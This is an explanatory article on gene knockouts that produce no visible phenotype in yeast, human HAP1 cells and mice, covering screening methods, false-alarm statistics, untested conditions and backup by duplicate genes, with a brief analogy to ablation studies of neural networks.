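# Gene knockouts that produce no phenotype, and what they teach about removing parts of neural networks

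## Gene knockouts and how often they change nothing

A gene knockout is the complete removal or disabling of one gene. Geneticists use knockouts to find out what genes do. They compare the altered organism with a normal one and attribute any difference to the missing gene. Often they find no difference. In baker's yeast, where the record is most complete, roughly seven in ten single-gene knockouts grow at a normal rate in ordinary laboratory food. A no-effect knockout is one that changes nothing the test measures, and biologists disagree about what to conclude from it.

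A gene is a stretch of DNA that encodes a product, usually a protein. The cell copies the gene into a short-lived molecule called messenger RNA and builds the protein from that copy. A phenotype is any observable trait of a cell or organism, such as its growth rate or shape. In the yeast and cell-line studies, fitness means growth relative to the unmodified strain, so a strain with a fitness of 0.9 grows at nine-tenths of the normal rate. A gene is essential if the cell or organism dies without it under the stated conditions. The conditions matter because a yeast cell that cannot make a particular amino acid will die in a broth that lacks it but thrive in one that contains it.

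A knockdown lowers a gene's activity without eliminating it, so researchers can use it where a knockout would kill the cell before they could study it. *Comprehensive interrogation of synthetic lethality in the DNA damage response* used knockdowns partly so that its screen could include essential DNA-repair genes.

### How the yeast strains are made and tracked

Many of the numbers in this debate come from one collection of strains of the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, which has about 6,000 genes. *The Yeast Deletion Collection* (Giaever and Nislow, 2014) describes how a consortium of laboratories built it between 1998 and 2002. For each gene, the consortium made a piece of DNA that carried resistance to the drug geneticin and had 45 DNA letters at each end that matched the sequence on that side of the target. Inside a yeast cell, the matching ends lined up with the chromosome, and the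 cell's recombination machinery replaced everything between the target's start and stop signals with the new piece. Geneticin then killed the cells that lacked the new piece. The researchers checked the survivors with PCR, a method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA, to confirm that the new junctions were present and the old gene was gone.

Yeast can live with one set of chromosomes or two. A cell with two sets survives the loss of one copy of an essential gene, so the collection can include strains for essential genes. For nonessential genes, it also includes strains with no working copy, which are the true knockouts.

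Each replacement piece also carries two 20-letter sequences, called barcodes, that identify the strain and allow a laboratory to test thousands of strains in one flask. In *Functional Profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae Genome* (2002), Giaever, Chu and colleagues mixed the viable knockouts in equal amounts, put about a thousand cells of each into a culture, and took samples after 5 and 15 generations. They then copied the barcodes from the mixed DNA and measured the amount of each. If a strain needs its missing gene, it grows slowly and its barcode becomes rarer.

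If a strain grows at a fraction $w$ of the normal rate (its fitness), then after $n$ generations of the unmodified strain, its abundance relative to that strain falls to $2^{(w-1)n}$ of the starting value. After 15 generations, a strain with a fitness of 0.9 is down to about 35%, which is easy to detect. A strain with a fitness of 0.99 is still at about 90%, and measurement noise can easily hide a drop that small.

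### The counts in yeast

*Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* (Winzeler and colleagues, 1999) describes the first third of the collection. Of 2,026 deleted genes, 17% were essential in rich medium, a broth that supplies nearly everything a yeast cell needs. The team assayed more than 500 strains in parallel, and 40% grew measurably worse in either rich medium or minimal medium, where cells must make most of their own building blocks.

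The full collection gave a similar figure for survival. Giaever and colleagues deleted 5,916 genes, 96.5% of those they attempted, and found 1,105 (18.7%) essential on rich glucose medium. About 15% of the viable strains grew slowly in rich medium, at 12% to 90% of the normal rate. About 69% of the deletions therefore had no detected effect on growth. Since the slow strains ranged only up to 90%, a strain growing at 95% of the normal rate would probably have been counted as unaffected.

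The 40% and 15% figures measure different things. The earlier figure, 40%, counts a defect in either of two media and comes from a much smaller set of strains. Neither figure is comparable with the most often quoted one, that about 80% of yeast genes are non-essential, because that figure counts every strain that survives, including those that barely grow.

Growth is also only one trait a geneticist could measure. Giaever and colleagues looked at 4,401 of the knockouts under a microscope and found 673 (about 15%) with an abnormal shape, such as elongated, round, pointed or clumped. Adding this number to the growth figure could double-count strains that have both defects.

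Faults in the collection bias the counts in both directions. The consortium left out 96 genes because their sequences were not unique in the genome, often because of duplication. Losing a gene that has a near-identical copy might have no visible effect, so this omission slightly lowers the count of no-effect knockouts. Other strains may look healthier than the deletion alone would leave them. Giaever and Nislow cite one study that found abnormal chromosome numbers in 8% of the single-set mutants, and another that found new mutations compensating for the original deletion. Some strains also look sick for reasons other than the loss of the target sequence. Deleting the sequence YDL023 made yeast sensitive to high concentrations of solutes, but the more likely cause is damage to *GPD1*, an overlapping gene known to help yeast cope with that stress. These faults are far too small to explain the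 69% figure.

### Human cells and mice

HAP1 is a human cell line that carries one set of chromosomes instead of the usual two, so a single cut is enough to disable a gene. In *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*, Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) made the cuts with CRISPR, an enzyme system that researchers steer to a chosen gene with a short guide RNA. The team delivered a library of guides to a large population of cells and, using the guides as the yeast studies used barcodes, measured which became rarer as the cells multiplied. Of 17,724 genes, 3,941 (22%) significantly changed fitness when disrupted, and the team classed 1,524 genes as essential. Switching between rich and minimal medium made a significant difference for only 38 genes. The project mainly mapped what happens when cells lose genes in pairs, but its single-gene results resemble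 those in yeast, with 78% of genes showing no detected effect on growth when disrupted.

In mice, by contrast, most of the knockouts studied have produced a phenotype. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium (IMPC) aims to knock out every protein-coding gene in a single inbred strain and examine each resulting line in the same way. According to Wilson, Bülbül Ataç and colleagues (2025), in *International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium*, the project involves 21 institutes in 15 countries and covers 16 categories of phenotype, including anatomy, clinical chemistry and aging. Birling, Yoshiki and Adams (2021), in *A resource of targeted mutant mouse lines for 5,061 genes*, reported that 72% of lines had at least one phenotype, including the 35.8% of lines in which the knockout killed some or all of the animals that carried it.

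The remaining 28% probably overestimates the share of knockouts with no effect, because some lines had not been through most of the tests. *Human and mouse essentiality screens as a resource for disease gene discovery* (Cacheiro, Muñoz-Fuentes et al., 2020) excluded 627 viable lines with data from fewer than half of the procedures. Of the other 3,819 genes, only 320 (8%) had knockouts that were viable and normal on every measure. Counting the excluded lines as normal would have raised the share to 21%.

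In *Investigating the effects of a cryptic splice site*, Nair, Steel and Lewis (2024) tabulated IMPC results as of June 2024 to check a possible flaw in the design of some knockouts. Their counts add up to 444 lines without a phenotype out of 3,496 tested, or 13%. The other 87% had at least one phenotype, but this figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier 72% because it covers only lines made with the consortium's older stem-cell method.

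| Organism or cell | Test | Number tested | No effect found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Growth in rich medium | 5,916 genes | about 69% | Giaever and colleagues |
| Yeast, viable knockouts only | Cell shape under a microscope | 4,401 strains | about 85% | Giaever and colleagues |
| Human HAP1 cells | Growth in culture | 17,724 genes | 78% | Billmann and colleagues |
| Mouse, 2021 report | Survival and broad examination | 5,061 genes | 28% | Birling and colleagues |
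| Mouse, well-tested genes | Survival and broad examination | 3,819 genes | 8% | Cacheiro and colleagues |
| Mouse, June 2024 data | Survival and broad examination | 3,496 lines | 13% | Nair and colleagues |

### Why the shares differ

Most of the gap between 78% and 8% comes from the tests. A growth test measures one trait. For mice, Cacheiro and colleagues report an average of 163 parameters per animal, and *Multivariate phenotype analysis enables genome-wide inference of mammalian gene function* reports more than 300 measurements per animal, from blood chemistry to behavior. A mouse also has more that can go wrong. Cells in a dish don't have to form a heart or skeleton, so they can lose the genes for doing so without growing any slower.

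The 2020 mouse study compared each mouse knockout with the effect of losing the corresponding gene in human cell lines. Some 3,370 of the well-tested genes were non-essential in the human cells, but losing 3,052 of them (91%) killed mice or left survivors with a measurable abnormality. Treating survival in a dish as evidence that a gene does nothing would therefore have been wrong about nine times in ten. The commentary *mSphere of Influence* repeats an adage geneticists have for this, "You get what you screen for." The comparison between mice and human cells is imperfect because a non-essential gene may still affect how fast a cell grows, and because mice differ from people.

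More measurements also mean more false alarms. If a laboratory ran 163 independent tests on a normal line, with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm on each, it would almost certainly find a false phenotype. With a one-in-ten-thousand threshold, it would do so for fewer than 2% of normal lines. The share of mice with a phenotype therefore depends on biology and on statistical rules that change over time. *The spectrum of gene intolerance to variation* (Cacheiro, Marengo and colleagues, 2025) updated the earlier classification, and 7.6% of the genes in both versions moved between "viable with phenotype" and "viable with no phenotype." Some gained a phenotype after new assays, while others lost theirs after changes to the statistics and to which data counted. In the notes to its November 2026 data release, IMPC (2026) reports 14,233 more phenotype calls than in the previous release, but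 warns that the two totals are not directly comparable because the analysis has changed.

### The inference in dispute

The question for the rest of the subject is whether a gene that can be deleted without effect therefore has no function. Few geneticists would claim this outright, but looser versions of the inference are easy to find. Each strain in the yeast deletion collection lacks one gene and still has nearly all the others, so the collection shows that yeast can spare any one of some 4,800 genes, not that it can spare them all at once. Yet Grant wrote in *Networked genes*, a short news item on yeast genetics, that yeast can survive with "only about 20%" of its genes intact.

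There are good reasons to doubt that genes with no knockout phenotype do nothing. Giaever and colleagues found that 67% of the non-essential yeast genes encode a protein similar to one in another organism, against 82% of the essential ones. Genes that did nothing would tend to decay through random mutation, so such similarities across species would be hard to explain. Natural selection also acts over far more generations than a laboratory experiment. By the formula above, a strain with a fitness of 0.999 would lose about 1% of its relative abundance over 15 generations, which the barcode test could hardly detect. Over 10,000 generations, its relative abundance would fall to a thousandth of its starting level.

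In the same paper, the researchers moved yeast from glucose to galactose, a different sugar. The cells raised the activity of many genes, but fewer than 7% of those genes were needed for optimal growth on galactose. In high salt, the figure was below 1%. So cells often raise the activity of genes whose loss doesn't measurably slow their growth in the same conditions. The extra activity might be wasteful, or it might do something that the growth test misses.

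Tong, Evangelista and colleagues took the large number of non-essential yeast genes as a sign of genetic buffering, in which the activity of some genes keeps the phenotype stable when other genes or the environment change. Biologists have proposed four main explanations for knockouts that change nothing, some of which are forms of buffering. The gene may matter only under conditions that the test left out. A duplicate gene may perform the same function. Many different parts of the network may adjust to compensate, without a spare copy of the gene. Finally, the cell may respond to the loss itself, for instance by raising the activity of related genes.

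Researchers who study artificial neural networks make the same inference from ablation, in which they remove or overwrite one component's output and see what changes. If the network performs as well as before, they may infer, perhaps wrongly, that the component played no part in the task.

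## The view that the gene matters under conditions not tested

In a standard growth test, yeast cells get sugar, amino acids and most other building blocks, the temperature stays at 30 °C, and no other species competes for the food. Yeast in the wild have to survive hunger, heat and poisons, and a gene that helps them do so may be useless in the flask. According to this view, most knockouts that show no effect do so because the test is poor. It may leave out the conditions in which the gene matters, or miss small effects in the conditions it includes.

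Some of the examples are undisputed. Yeast can live on glucose without respiring, but it needs its respiration genes when its only carbon source is ethanol or glycerol, as *Why are essential genes essential?* notes. Conversely, the gene *FAS2*, which encodes part of the enzyme that makes long-chain fatty acids, counts as essential, yet a strain without it survives if the medium contains fatty acids. Other genes serve a stage of life that a growth test in rich medium doesn't reach. Yeast makes spores when it starves, and Giaever and Nislow describe a screen that brought the number of genes implicated in making spores to about 400.

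### Testing in more conditions

*The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (Hillenmeyer and colleagues, 2008) provides the main evidence that the usual test is too narrow. The researchers ran 1,144 assays, each of which exposed the deletion strains to a chemical or an environmental stress, and measured how well every strain grew. They found that 97% of the gene deletions had a measurable growth phenotype in at least one assay, and concluded that nearly all genes are "essential for optimal growth in at least one condition." A gene is usually called essential if the strain dies without it, but here the strain only had to grow less well.

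The assays used both full knockouts and strains that had lost only one of a gene's two copies. Giaever and Nislow report that about 97% of the one-copy strains (the match with the other figure is a coincidence) show no detectable phenotype unless something stresses the cells. Some of the phenotypes that Hillenmeyer and colleagues found may therefore come from halving a gene's dose rather than from removing the gene.

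### Whether the new phenotypes are real

With so many assays, some strains will look sick by chance. How many depends on the threshold, which is how far a strain's growth must fall below its usual range to count as a defect. Berkeley Lab's *Analysis Procedure* gives the rule for the 2002 yeast study. For each strain, the researchers calculated how probable its barcode signal would be if the cells were growing in ordinary rich medium, and used the negative natural logarithm of that probability as a score. A strain counted as defective if it scored above 20 in both 5-generation experiments and above 100 in both 15-generation experiments. A score of 20 corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because real measurement errors rarely follow the assumed curve that far out, but the rule is still strict because a strain had to meet the threshold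 in all four experiments.

A looser rule could produce a figure like 97% from noise alone. If a strain with no real defects goes through $n$ independent tests, each with a probability $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 1,144 tests per strain, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would make about 11% of healthy strains appear to have a phenotype. At 1 in 1,000, 68% would, and at about 1 in 330, 97% would. The headline figure alone therefore cannot show whether the defects are real. Better evidence would be the same strains showing defects repeatedly in related conditions, since random errors would not produce that pattern.

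VanderSluis, Hess and colleagues (2014) provide data that can answer this question in *Broad metabolic sensitivity profiling of a prototrophic yeast deletion collection*. They grew 4,772 knockouts on 28 media, pairing each of four carbon sources with each of seven nitrogen sources, and photographed the colonies over time to estimate growth rates. They then compared each strain's growth on a medium with its growth on a reference medium of glucose and ammonium, adjusting for differences in how fast normal yeast grows on the two. They included 701 replicates of unmodified yeast to measure how much healthy strains vary by chance. The results with glycerol as the carbon source were too noisy to use, which left 21 media.

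They set a lenient threshold, at which about 20% of the effects they reported would be false. Their table lists about 9,000 cases of unexpectedly slow growth, so some 1,800 would be errors. If these errors were scattered at random, about three strains in ten would have at least one, so a single slow result on one medium is weak evidence. Repeated results are much stronger evidence. The team called a gene galactose-sensitive if its loss slowed growth on at least four of the seven galactose media, and 565 genes met this standard. Random errors at the stated rate would produce fewer than one such gene on average.

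That calculation assumes that the errors on different media are independent, and they may not be. Every score depends on the same reference measurement, so a strain that happened to grow too well on the reference plates would appear to grow poorly on every other medium. Three earlier studies had each identified galactose-sensitive genes, and the 565 genes include about half of each study's list, far more than expected by chance. But when the team regrew 40 mutants in liquid, the condition-specific scores had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with those from the plates, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The overall pattern therefore looks real, but many individual results may not be.

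Of the 565 genes, 385 had not appeared in the earlier studies, and 47% of these showed no galactose phenotype when ammonium was the only nitrogen source. An experimenter who tested galactose in the usual way would have missed them. Because a phenotype can depend on a combination of conditions, testing foods one at a time would not cover the possibilities. VanderSluis and colleagues also looked separately at strains that grew at more than 98% of the normal rate on a standard medium, and they report many condition-specific effects among them. To see what errors alone would produce, they randomly assigned the expected number of false positives among all the genes 1,000 times and counted the effects per gene each time. Strains that already grew poorly on standard medium still tended to have more of these sensitivities (a correlation of 0.33), so some of the effects found under new conditions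 are further effects of genes that already had a phenotype.

A real phenotype may also reveal little about why yeast has the gene. Many of the chemicals in such screens are drugs that wild yeast never meets. Giaever and Nislow note that genes for moving material between the cell's compartments turn up in nearly all genome-wide screens, especially those with drugs. They also note that the vacuole, a compartment that yeast uses partly to detoxify foreign substances, depends on this transport. A strain with a damaged vacuole could be sensitive to dozens of drugs for that reason alone. Hillenmeyer's result is good evidence that few yeast genes do nothing, but weaker evidence that each one is useful under its own set of natural conditions.

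### Small effects in the usual conditions

The blunt-test argument does not depend on new conditions. In 1998 Thatcher and colleagues took a random set of yeast strains with disrupted genes and grew each one in direct competition with its unmodified parent, in rich medium under normal conditions. A substantial majority of the strains with no obvious defect were at a significant disadvantage. The team's "marginal benefit" hypothesis is that many genes contribute to growth even under routine conditions, but too little for conventional methods to detect.

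Growing two strains in competition is more sensitive than measuring them separately because they share a flask, so a slightly warmer incubator or a weaker batch of broth affects both equally. Fink and Manhart (2024) call competition the ideal approach because it mimics what happens when a new mutation arises among normal cells. However, the experimenter needs a way to tell the strains apart.

Breslow and colleagues (2008) solved this with fluorescent labels and flow cytometry, in which a machine passes cells one by one through a beam of light and counts them by color. The method is precise because it counts many cells. Counting 10,000 cells of each color gives a random error of about 1.4% in their ratio, small enough to detect the 10% drop that a strain with a fitness of 0.99 shows after 15 generations. Giaever and Nislow say the method reproducibly detects fitness differences of 1%. When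 Breslow and colleagues applied it to the deletion collection, they found most genes do contribute to growth.

Comparisons among older screens support the same conclusion. Giaever and Nislow describe three searches for genes that yeast needs for respiration, all of which judged growth by looking at colonies. The three had 176 genes in common, about half of each list. A barcode competition experiment had found all 176 and about 300 others. Those others were strongly enriched for genes involved in respiration and in making proteins, whereas they should have been a random assortment if they were mostly errors. The competition had apparently detected real defects that the colony tests missed.

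Even the best of these assays miss some fitness differences that natural selection can act on. A knockout with a fitness of 0.999 grows 0.1% more slowly than normal yeast. If a laboratory grows a colony from a single cell of each strain for the time normal yeast takes to divide 20 times, the normal colony reaches $2^{20}$ cells, or about a million, and the mutant colony reaches $2^{19.98}$, which is 1.4% fewer. If the colonies have the same shape, their diameters differ by about 0.5%, or a hundredth of a millimeter in a colony two millimeters wide. If cell counts vary by 5% between colonies of the same strain, the laboratory would need about a hundred colonies of each strain for the difference in average count to reach twice its standard error.

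In a very large population, the same disadvantage would cut the mutant's relative abundance to a thousandth over 10,000 generations, as calculated earlier. At 90 minutes a generation, that is less than two years of uninterrupted growth.

Population size matters because chance can overwhelm a small disadvantage. Let $s$ be the fraction by which the mutants fall behind in each generation, here about 0.0007. According to a standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, the probability that the descendants of one mutant cell eventually take over a population of $N$ cells is approximately

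$$\frac{e^{2s}-1}{e^{2Ns}-1}.$$

For a mutation with no effect, the probability is $1/N$. In a population of 100, the mutant's chance is 0.93%, close to the 1% for a harmless mutation. In a population of 10,000, its chance is about one in 760 million, about 75,000 times lower than a harmless mutation's. Selection in a large population can therefore preserve a gene whose loss has no visible effect in the laboratory. The example shows only that this is possible. Showing that a particular gene survived for this reason would require measuring the effect of losing it or finding signs of selection in its sequence.

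Small effects also cannot fully explain why cells cope so well without some genes. If a cell loses a protein entirely and grows 1% more slowly, the knockout does have an effect, but it is still puzzling that the effect is so small.

### Traits other than growth

A growth test can also miss large changes in a cell that don't affect its growth. In *Systematic profiling of cellular phenotypes with spotted cell microarrays*, researchers printed cells from 4,848 deletion strains onto glass slides and photographed them under a microscope. About 2,000 strains (41%) had an atypical size, shape, budding pattern or tendency to clump. Giaever and colleagues had found abnormal shapes in only 15% of their strains. Part of the gap probably reflects a more generous standard, because the higher figure covers more traits and includes abnormalities "of varying degree," which two people scored by eye.

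Raamsdonk and colleagues (2001) found that levels of metabolites, the small molecules that a cell's enzymes convert into one another, could reveal the effect of deletions that left the growth rate unchanged. *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* also reports detectable metabolic effects in mutants with no growth phenotype.

This can happen in a pathway where one enzyme converts molecule A into molecule B at a rate proportional to the amount of enzyme times the concentration of A. If a deletion halves the amount of enzyme, A at first arrives faster than the remaining enzyme can convert it, so A accumulates. Once its concentration has doubled, the conversion runs at the old rate again. The cell then gets as much B and grows as fast as before, so a growth test detects no change. A metabolite test shows the extra A and, because A lies just before the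 affected step, gives a clue to where the missing gene acts.

Raamsdonk's result supports the claim that growth is too coarse a measure. It fits the network explanation just as well, because the extra A keeps the pathway running. A more sensitive test can therefore show that a gene was active all along without ruling out that the network compensated for its loss.

### What the view leaves unexplained

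The narrow-test argument has so far found much less support in human cells than in yeast. *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles* reports that 38 genes, about 0.2% of those tested, mattered differently to human HAP1 cells in rich and minimal medium. The comparison used 18 screens in rich medium and 21 in minimal medium, so the low number is unlikely to be due to a lack of repetition. In yeast, replacing ammonium with the amino acid proline, while keeping glucose as the carbon source, slowed 417 of VanderSluis's 4,772 strains more than expected, or nearly 9%. The two studies used different thresholds, and "minimal" means something different for human cells, because their medium must contain the nine amino acids they cannot make. Even so, the HAP1 result is a reason not to assume that any change of diet will expose many hidden phenotypes.

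The result is also narrow. Two media are a small sample of the conditions human cells meet in the body, and the mouse knockouts show how much tests in a dish can miss. A cell's other genes are in effect part of the test conditions too, and changing the cells may matter more than changing the medium. Of the 1,524 genes essential in HAP1 cells, 293 (19%) were not essential in most of the cancer cell lines used for comparison.

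This is also a problem for the yeast evidence, because almost all of it comes from one genetic background. The parent strain of the standard deletion collection carries mutations that prevent it from making histidine, leucine and uracil. The collection's builders included these mutations to make genetic manipulation easier and thought they were harmless. Acton, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative functional genomic screens of three yeast deletion collections reveal unexpected effects*, summarize evidence that the mutations slow growth, reduce survival during starvation and change the activity of other genes. By their count, 76% of yeast gene annotations come from this genotype.

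One group had tried to repair the defect by giving each strain a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, with working copies of the missing genes. Another had crossed the strains with yeast that could make the nutrients. Acton and colleagues compared both repaired collections with the original in 250 experiments and found that each repair had created new problems. In the plasmid collection, 73 genes appeared to be necessary when the medium lacked histidine, leucine or uracil, but many of them were already known to help cells keep their chromosomes. The strains without these genes were probably losing the plasmid. In the crossed collection, which VanderSluis and colleagues had built and used, 54% of 849 strains known to grow slowly were undetectable, compared with 11% in the original. Many had probably died out during selection for growth on minimal medium, so their screen on 28 media may have missed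 some of the genes with the strongest effects.

The effect of deleting *CPA1*, which helps yeast make the amino acid arginine, varies greatly with the genetic background. In the original collection and the plasmid collection, strains without *CPA1* grew poorly only when the medium lacked arginine. In the crossed collection, the same deletion caused severe defects in every condition except minimal medium and medium without uracil. The strains in that collection also lack *CAN1*, which encodes the main transporter that imports arginine.

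*CPA1* also helps to separate two situations that look identical in a growth test. Yeast doesn't need its spore-making genes while it grows in rich medium, so deleting one has no effect there and no other gene has to compensate. But the cell needs arginine in every medium, and *CAN1* buffers the loss of *CPA1* in rich medium by letting the cell import the arginine it can no longer make. This buffering became visible only when a strain lacked both genes; with *CPA1* alone deleted, it looks like a gene that matters only in media without arginine.

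## The view that a duplicate gene does the same work

*CAN1* can compensate for the loss of *CPA1* in rich medium, although the two genes are unrelated and do different jobs. A second copy of the missing gene is a more obvious substitute. Cells occasionally duplicate stretches of DNA by mistake, and genes in one genome that descend from a single duplicated gene are called paralogs. If two paralogs still do the same job, a cell can lose either one with little effect. Even if the job is vital, a geneticist who deletes one gene at a time won't discover that.

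A duplication can involve one gene or the whole genome. An ancestor of baker's yeast duplicated its entire genome about 100 million years ago. Most of the extra copies have since disappeared, but yeast today has about 550 pairs of paralogs, according to *Non-redundant roles for paralogous proteins in the yeast glucose-sensing pathway* (Si, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025).

### How one copy covers for the other

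In the simplest arrangement, both copies are always active and either makes enough product alone, so the cell doesn't have to respond to the loss of one. If a cell needs 40 units of a protein and each copy supplies 50, losing one copy still leaves enough. If it needs 80, the remaining copy falls 30 units short unless its output rises.

In 2005 Kafri, Bar-Even and Pilpel argued that the output does rise. They combined data from some 40 yeast studies and concluded that a backup gene normally does other work and takes over only when the main gene fails, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Backups for the Gene Team* (2005). They proposed a feedback mechanism in which a working gene uses up most of its raw material. When the gene fails, the unused material activates transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on, and these activate the backup. In the enzyme pathway described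 earlier, molecule A accumulated after a deletion. Under Kafri's proposal, such a buildup could also switch on a second gene.

Kafri's team inferred this from patterns in other people's data. DeLuna, Springer and colleagues (2010) tested it directly in *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels*. They attached a fluorescent label to one protein of each pair, so that a cell's brightness showed how much of that protein it contained. They then compared normal cells with cells lacking the paralog, grown in the same well. Of the 202 proteins they could measure reliably in rich medium, 29 changed in abundance when the paralog was missing, and 23 of those increased, by a median of 1.7-fold. As a control, they deleted unrelated genes instead of paralogs, and the labeled proteins changed no more than measurement noise would predict.

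The increases depended on whether the cell needed the pair's product. Yeast lacking both *LYS20* and *LYS21* dies unless its medium contains the amino acid lysine. Deleting *LYS21* raised the amount of Lys20 protein in medium without lysine, but not when the team added lysine. Two other pairs behaved the same way with asparagine and serine. A shortage of the pair's product therefore seems to trigger the increase, as Kafri's feedback would require. Transcriptional adaptation, which a later section covers, is instead a response to the decay of a mutated gene's messenger RNA.

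The remaining copy often does not increase its output. In minimal medium, for example, only half of the pairs known to buffer each other showed an increase. In the other half, the remaining copy's usual output was apparently enough.

### Deleting both copies

Gu and colleagues showed in 2003 that yeast genes with a paralog are more often dispensable than genes without one. This could be because paralogs compensate for each other, or because unimportant genes are more likely to persist in two copies. Deleting both copies can help distinguish these explanations. If the paralogs compensate for each other, losing both should slow growth more than the two single knockouts predict, whereas if neither matters, losing both should have little effect.

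Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, measured growth in rich medium after single and double deletions of 201 duplicate gene pairs and, for comparison, 90 pairs of unrelated genes that had no paralogs. In 69 of the duplicate pairs (34%), the double knockout grew significantly worse than predicted. In 49 of these, cells survived either deletion alone but did not grow at all with both, which geneticists call synthetic lethality. Only two of the 90 unrelated pairs did worse than predicted, about as many as the team expected from measurement error.

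Dean's team calls all 69 pairs redundant, but defines redundancy only by growth. Two genes with different biochemical jobs would qualify if one could partly make up for the loss of the other. The 34% is also somewhat high for duplicates in general, because the team left out 32 pairs in which one gene was already known to be essential. The cell dies without that gene, so its duplicate clearly doesn't cover for it. Counting those pairs as non-redundant would lower the share to about 31%, if the 56 pairs that the team never finished resemble the rest. The type of gene affects the share even more. Among pairs that encode parts of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, 30 of 36 were redundant, compared with 39 of 165 other pairs (24%).

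The researchers also estimated how much of each pair's work the two genes shared. Suppose each single knockout grows at 95% of the normal rate. If the losses acted independently, the double knockout would grow at about 90%. If it grows at 60%, growth has fallen by 40 percentage points, 30 of which are lost only when both genes are gone. The shared work then accounts for about three-quarters of the pair's contribution. The team could calculate this for 30 pairs in which the double knockout survived but grew at less than 90% of the normal rate. The shared portion exceeded 29% in half of these pairs and 69% in about a quarter.

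Genes can also interact because they work on related tasks, even if they share no function inherited from a common ancestor. To check how much this could explain, Dean and colleagues looked at 318 pairs of genes that help yeast cope with DNA damage. The shared portion exceeded 29% in only 17% of the pairs, and 69% in only 3%. The team acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because these genes differ from the duplicates in other ways. But it suggests that related work alone would not produce as much overlap as the duplicates show.

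DeLuna, Vetsigian and colleagues (2008), in *Exposing the fitness contribution of duplicated genes*, reached a similar conclusion for metabolic genes by growing strains in competition, a more sensitive method. They found that overlap between paralogs was enough to explain why yeast could do without either copy. They also used the extra harm from losing both copies as a minimum estimate of how important the original gene had been before the duplication. That minimum was at least as large as the average harm from deleting a gene that had not kept a duplicate from the genome duplication. This is strong evidence against the idea that these duplicates are dispensable because their work is unimportant.

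### Backup without redundancy

*Backup without redundancy* (Ihmels, Collins and colleagues, 2007) used two existing maps of what happens when yeast loses genes in pairs, covering 90 genes with exactly one paralog and 300 with none. Among the genes with a paralog, 67% had little or no effect on growth when deleted, compared with 47% of those without. For 90 genes, that difference amounts to 17 more dispensable genes than expected. Exactly 17 of the dispensable duplicates had a strong negative interaction with their paralog, meaning that losing both did much more harm than the single losses predicted. Backup by paralogs could therefore account for the whole difference. But 59 duplicates were dispensable in all, so something else must explain why the other 42 were.

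The paper's title refers to what the team found when it looked more closely at the 17, which was that the paralogs provided backup in rich medium but were not redundant in the sense of being interchangeable. If a paralog could do everything the missing gene did, the cell would be no worse off whatever else went wrong, and the missing gene would interact strongly only with its paralog. But the buffered genes had about as many negative interactions with other genes as genes in general. Across 51 drugs and growth conditions, deleting one of them did at least as much harm on average as deleting other genes.

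A pair of genes can behave this way if gene A does jobs 1 and 2 while gene B does jobs 1 and 3. The cell can lose either gene when it needs only job 1, but it must keep A when it also needs job 2.

Some pairs have the same function but still can't fully replace each other. Yeast needs large quantities of histones, the proteins that package DNA. In two pairs of histone genes in the study, both copies make identical proteins, and either copy can compensate for the loss of the other in rich medium. But losing one copy was harmful in combination with many other deletions. Ihmels and colleagues suggest that yeast keeps both copies because it needs their combined output.

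Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, disputed the idea that backup can occur with so little functional similarity. Among their 494 duplicate pairs, 39.5% of those left from the whole-genome duplication and 18.4% of those from smaller duplications had significant negative interactions, compared with about 7% of random pairs. They argued that earlier studies had compared everything two paralogs do, although backup requires only one shared function. When they scored each pair by its most closely matching recorded functions, genes in higher-scoring pairs were more likely to buffer each other. A classifier using this score and three others distinguished buffering from non-buffering pairs moderately well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The recorded functions may not be fully independent evidence, because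 curators sometimes assign a function to a gene based on its similarity to another.

The two studies are compatible if redundancy applies to particular jobs. Paralogs that back each other up share at least one job, and most also have jobs of their own. The disagreement is then mostly about which of these facts to call "redundancy".

Si and colleagues recently studied the two pathways that yeast uses to sense glucose, which contain many paralogs. They put the gene for a fluorescent protein under the control of a DNA sequence that becomes active when glucose is scarce, deleted pathway genes one at a time, and measured how brightly the cells glowed. Deleting *RAS2* raised the signal in high glucose, while deleting its paralog *RAS1* had little or no effect. They could not delete one essential gene, so they also made strains in which a plant hormone triggered the rapid destruction of a chosen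 protein. Using the results from both methods, they judged at least six of eight paralog pairs to be non-redundant.

Deleting *SNF3* did not change the response to either high or low glucose, but it weakened the response to maltose and strengthened the responses to mannose and fructose. These results are compatible with the double-deletion studies, because a fluorescent signal can change without any effect on growth. Deleting *GPB1*, *GPB2*, *TPK3* or *RGT2* changed the signal, but destroying the corresponding protein did not, perhaps because some of the protein remained or because the deletion strains had more time to adjust.

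### Why mutation has not removed the overlap

If either of two genes is enough on its own, a mutation that breaks one of them does no harm, so natural selection will not remove the mutation. Krakauer and Nowak (1999), in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes*, review why this makes a perfect spare copy unstable.

By the formula in the previous section, a harmless mutation has a probability of $1/N$ of taking over a population of $N$ cells. If each copy of a gene breaks with probability $u$ per cell division, about $2Nu$ cells per generation acquire a break in one of the two copies. The chance that one of these mutations will eventually take over is therefore $2Nu \times 1/N = 2u$ per generation, whatever the population size. If $u$ is one in ten million, the average wait for a mutation that will take over is five million generations, or about 14,000 years for yeast that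 divides once a day. The mutation then needs time to spread, and needs more in a large population, but the genome duplication was 100 million years ago.

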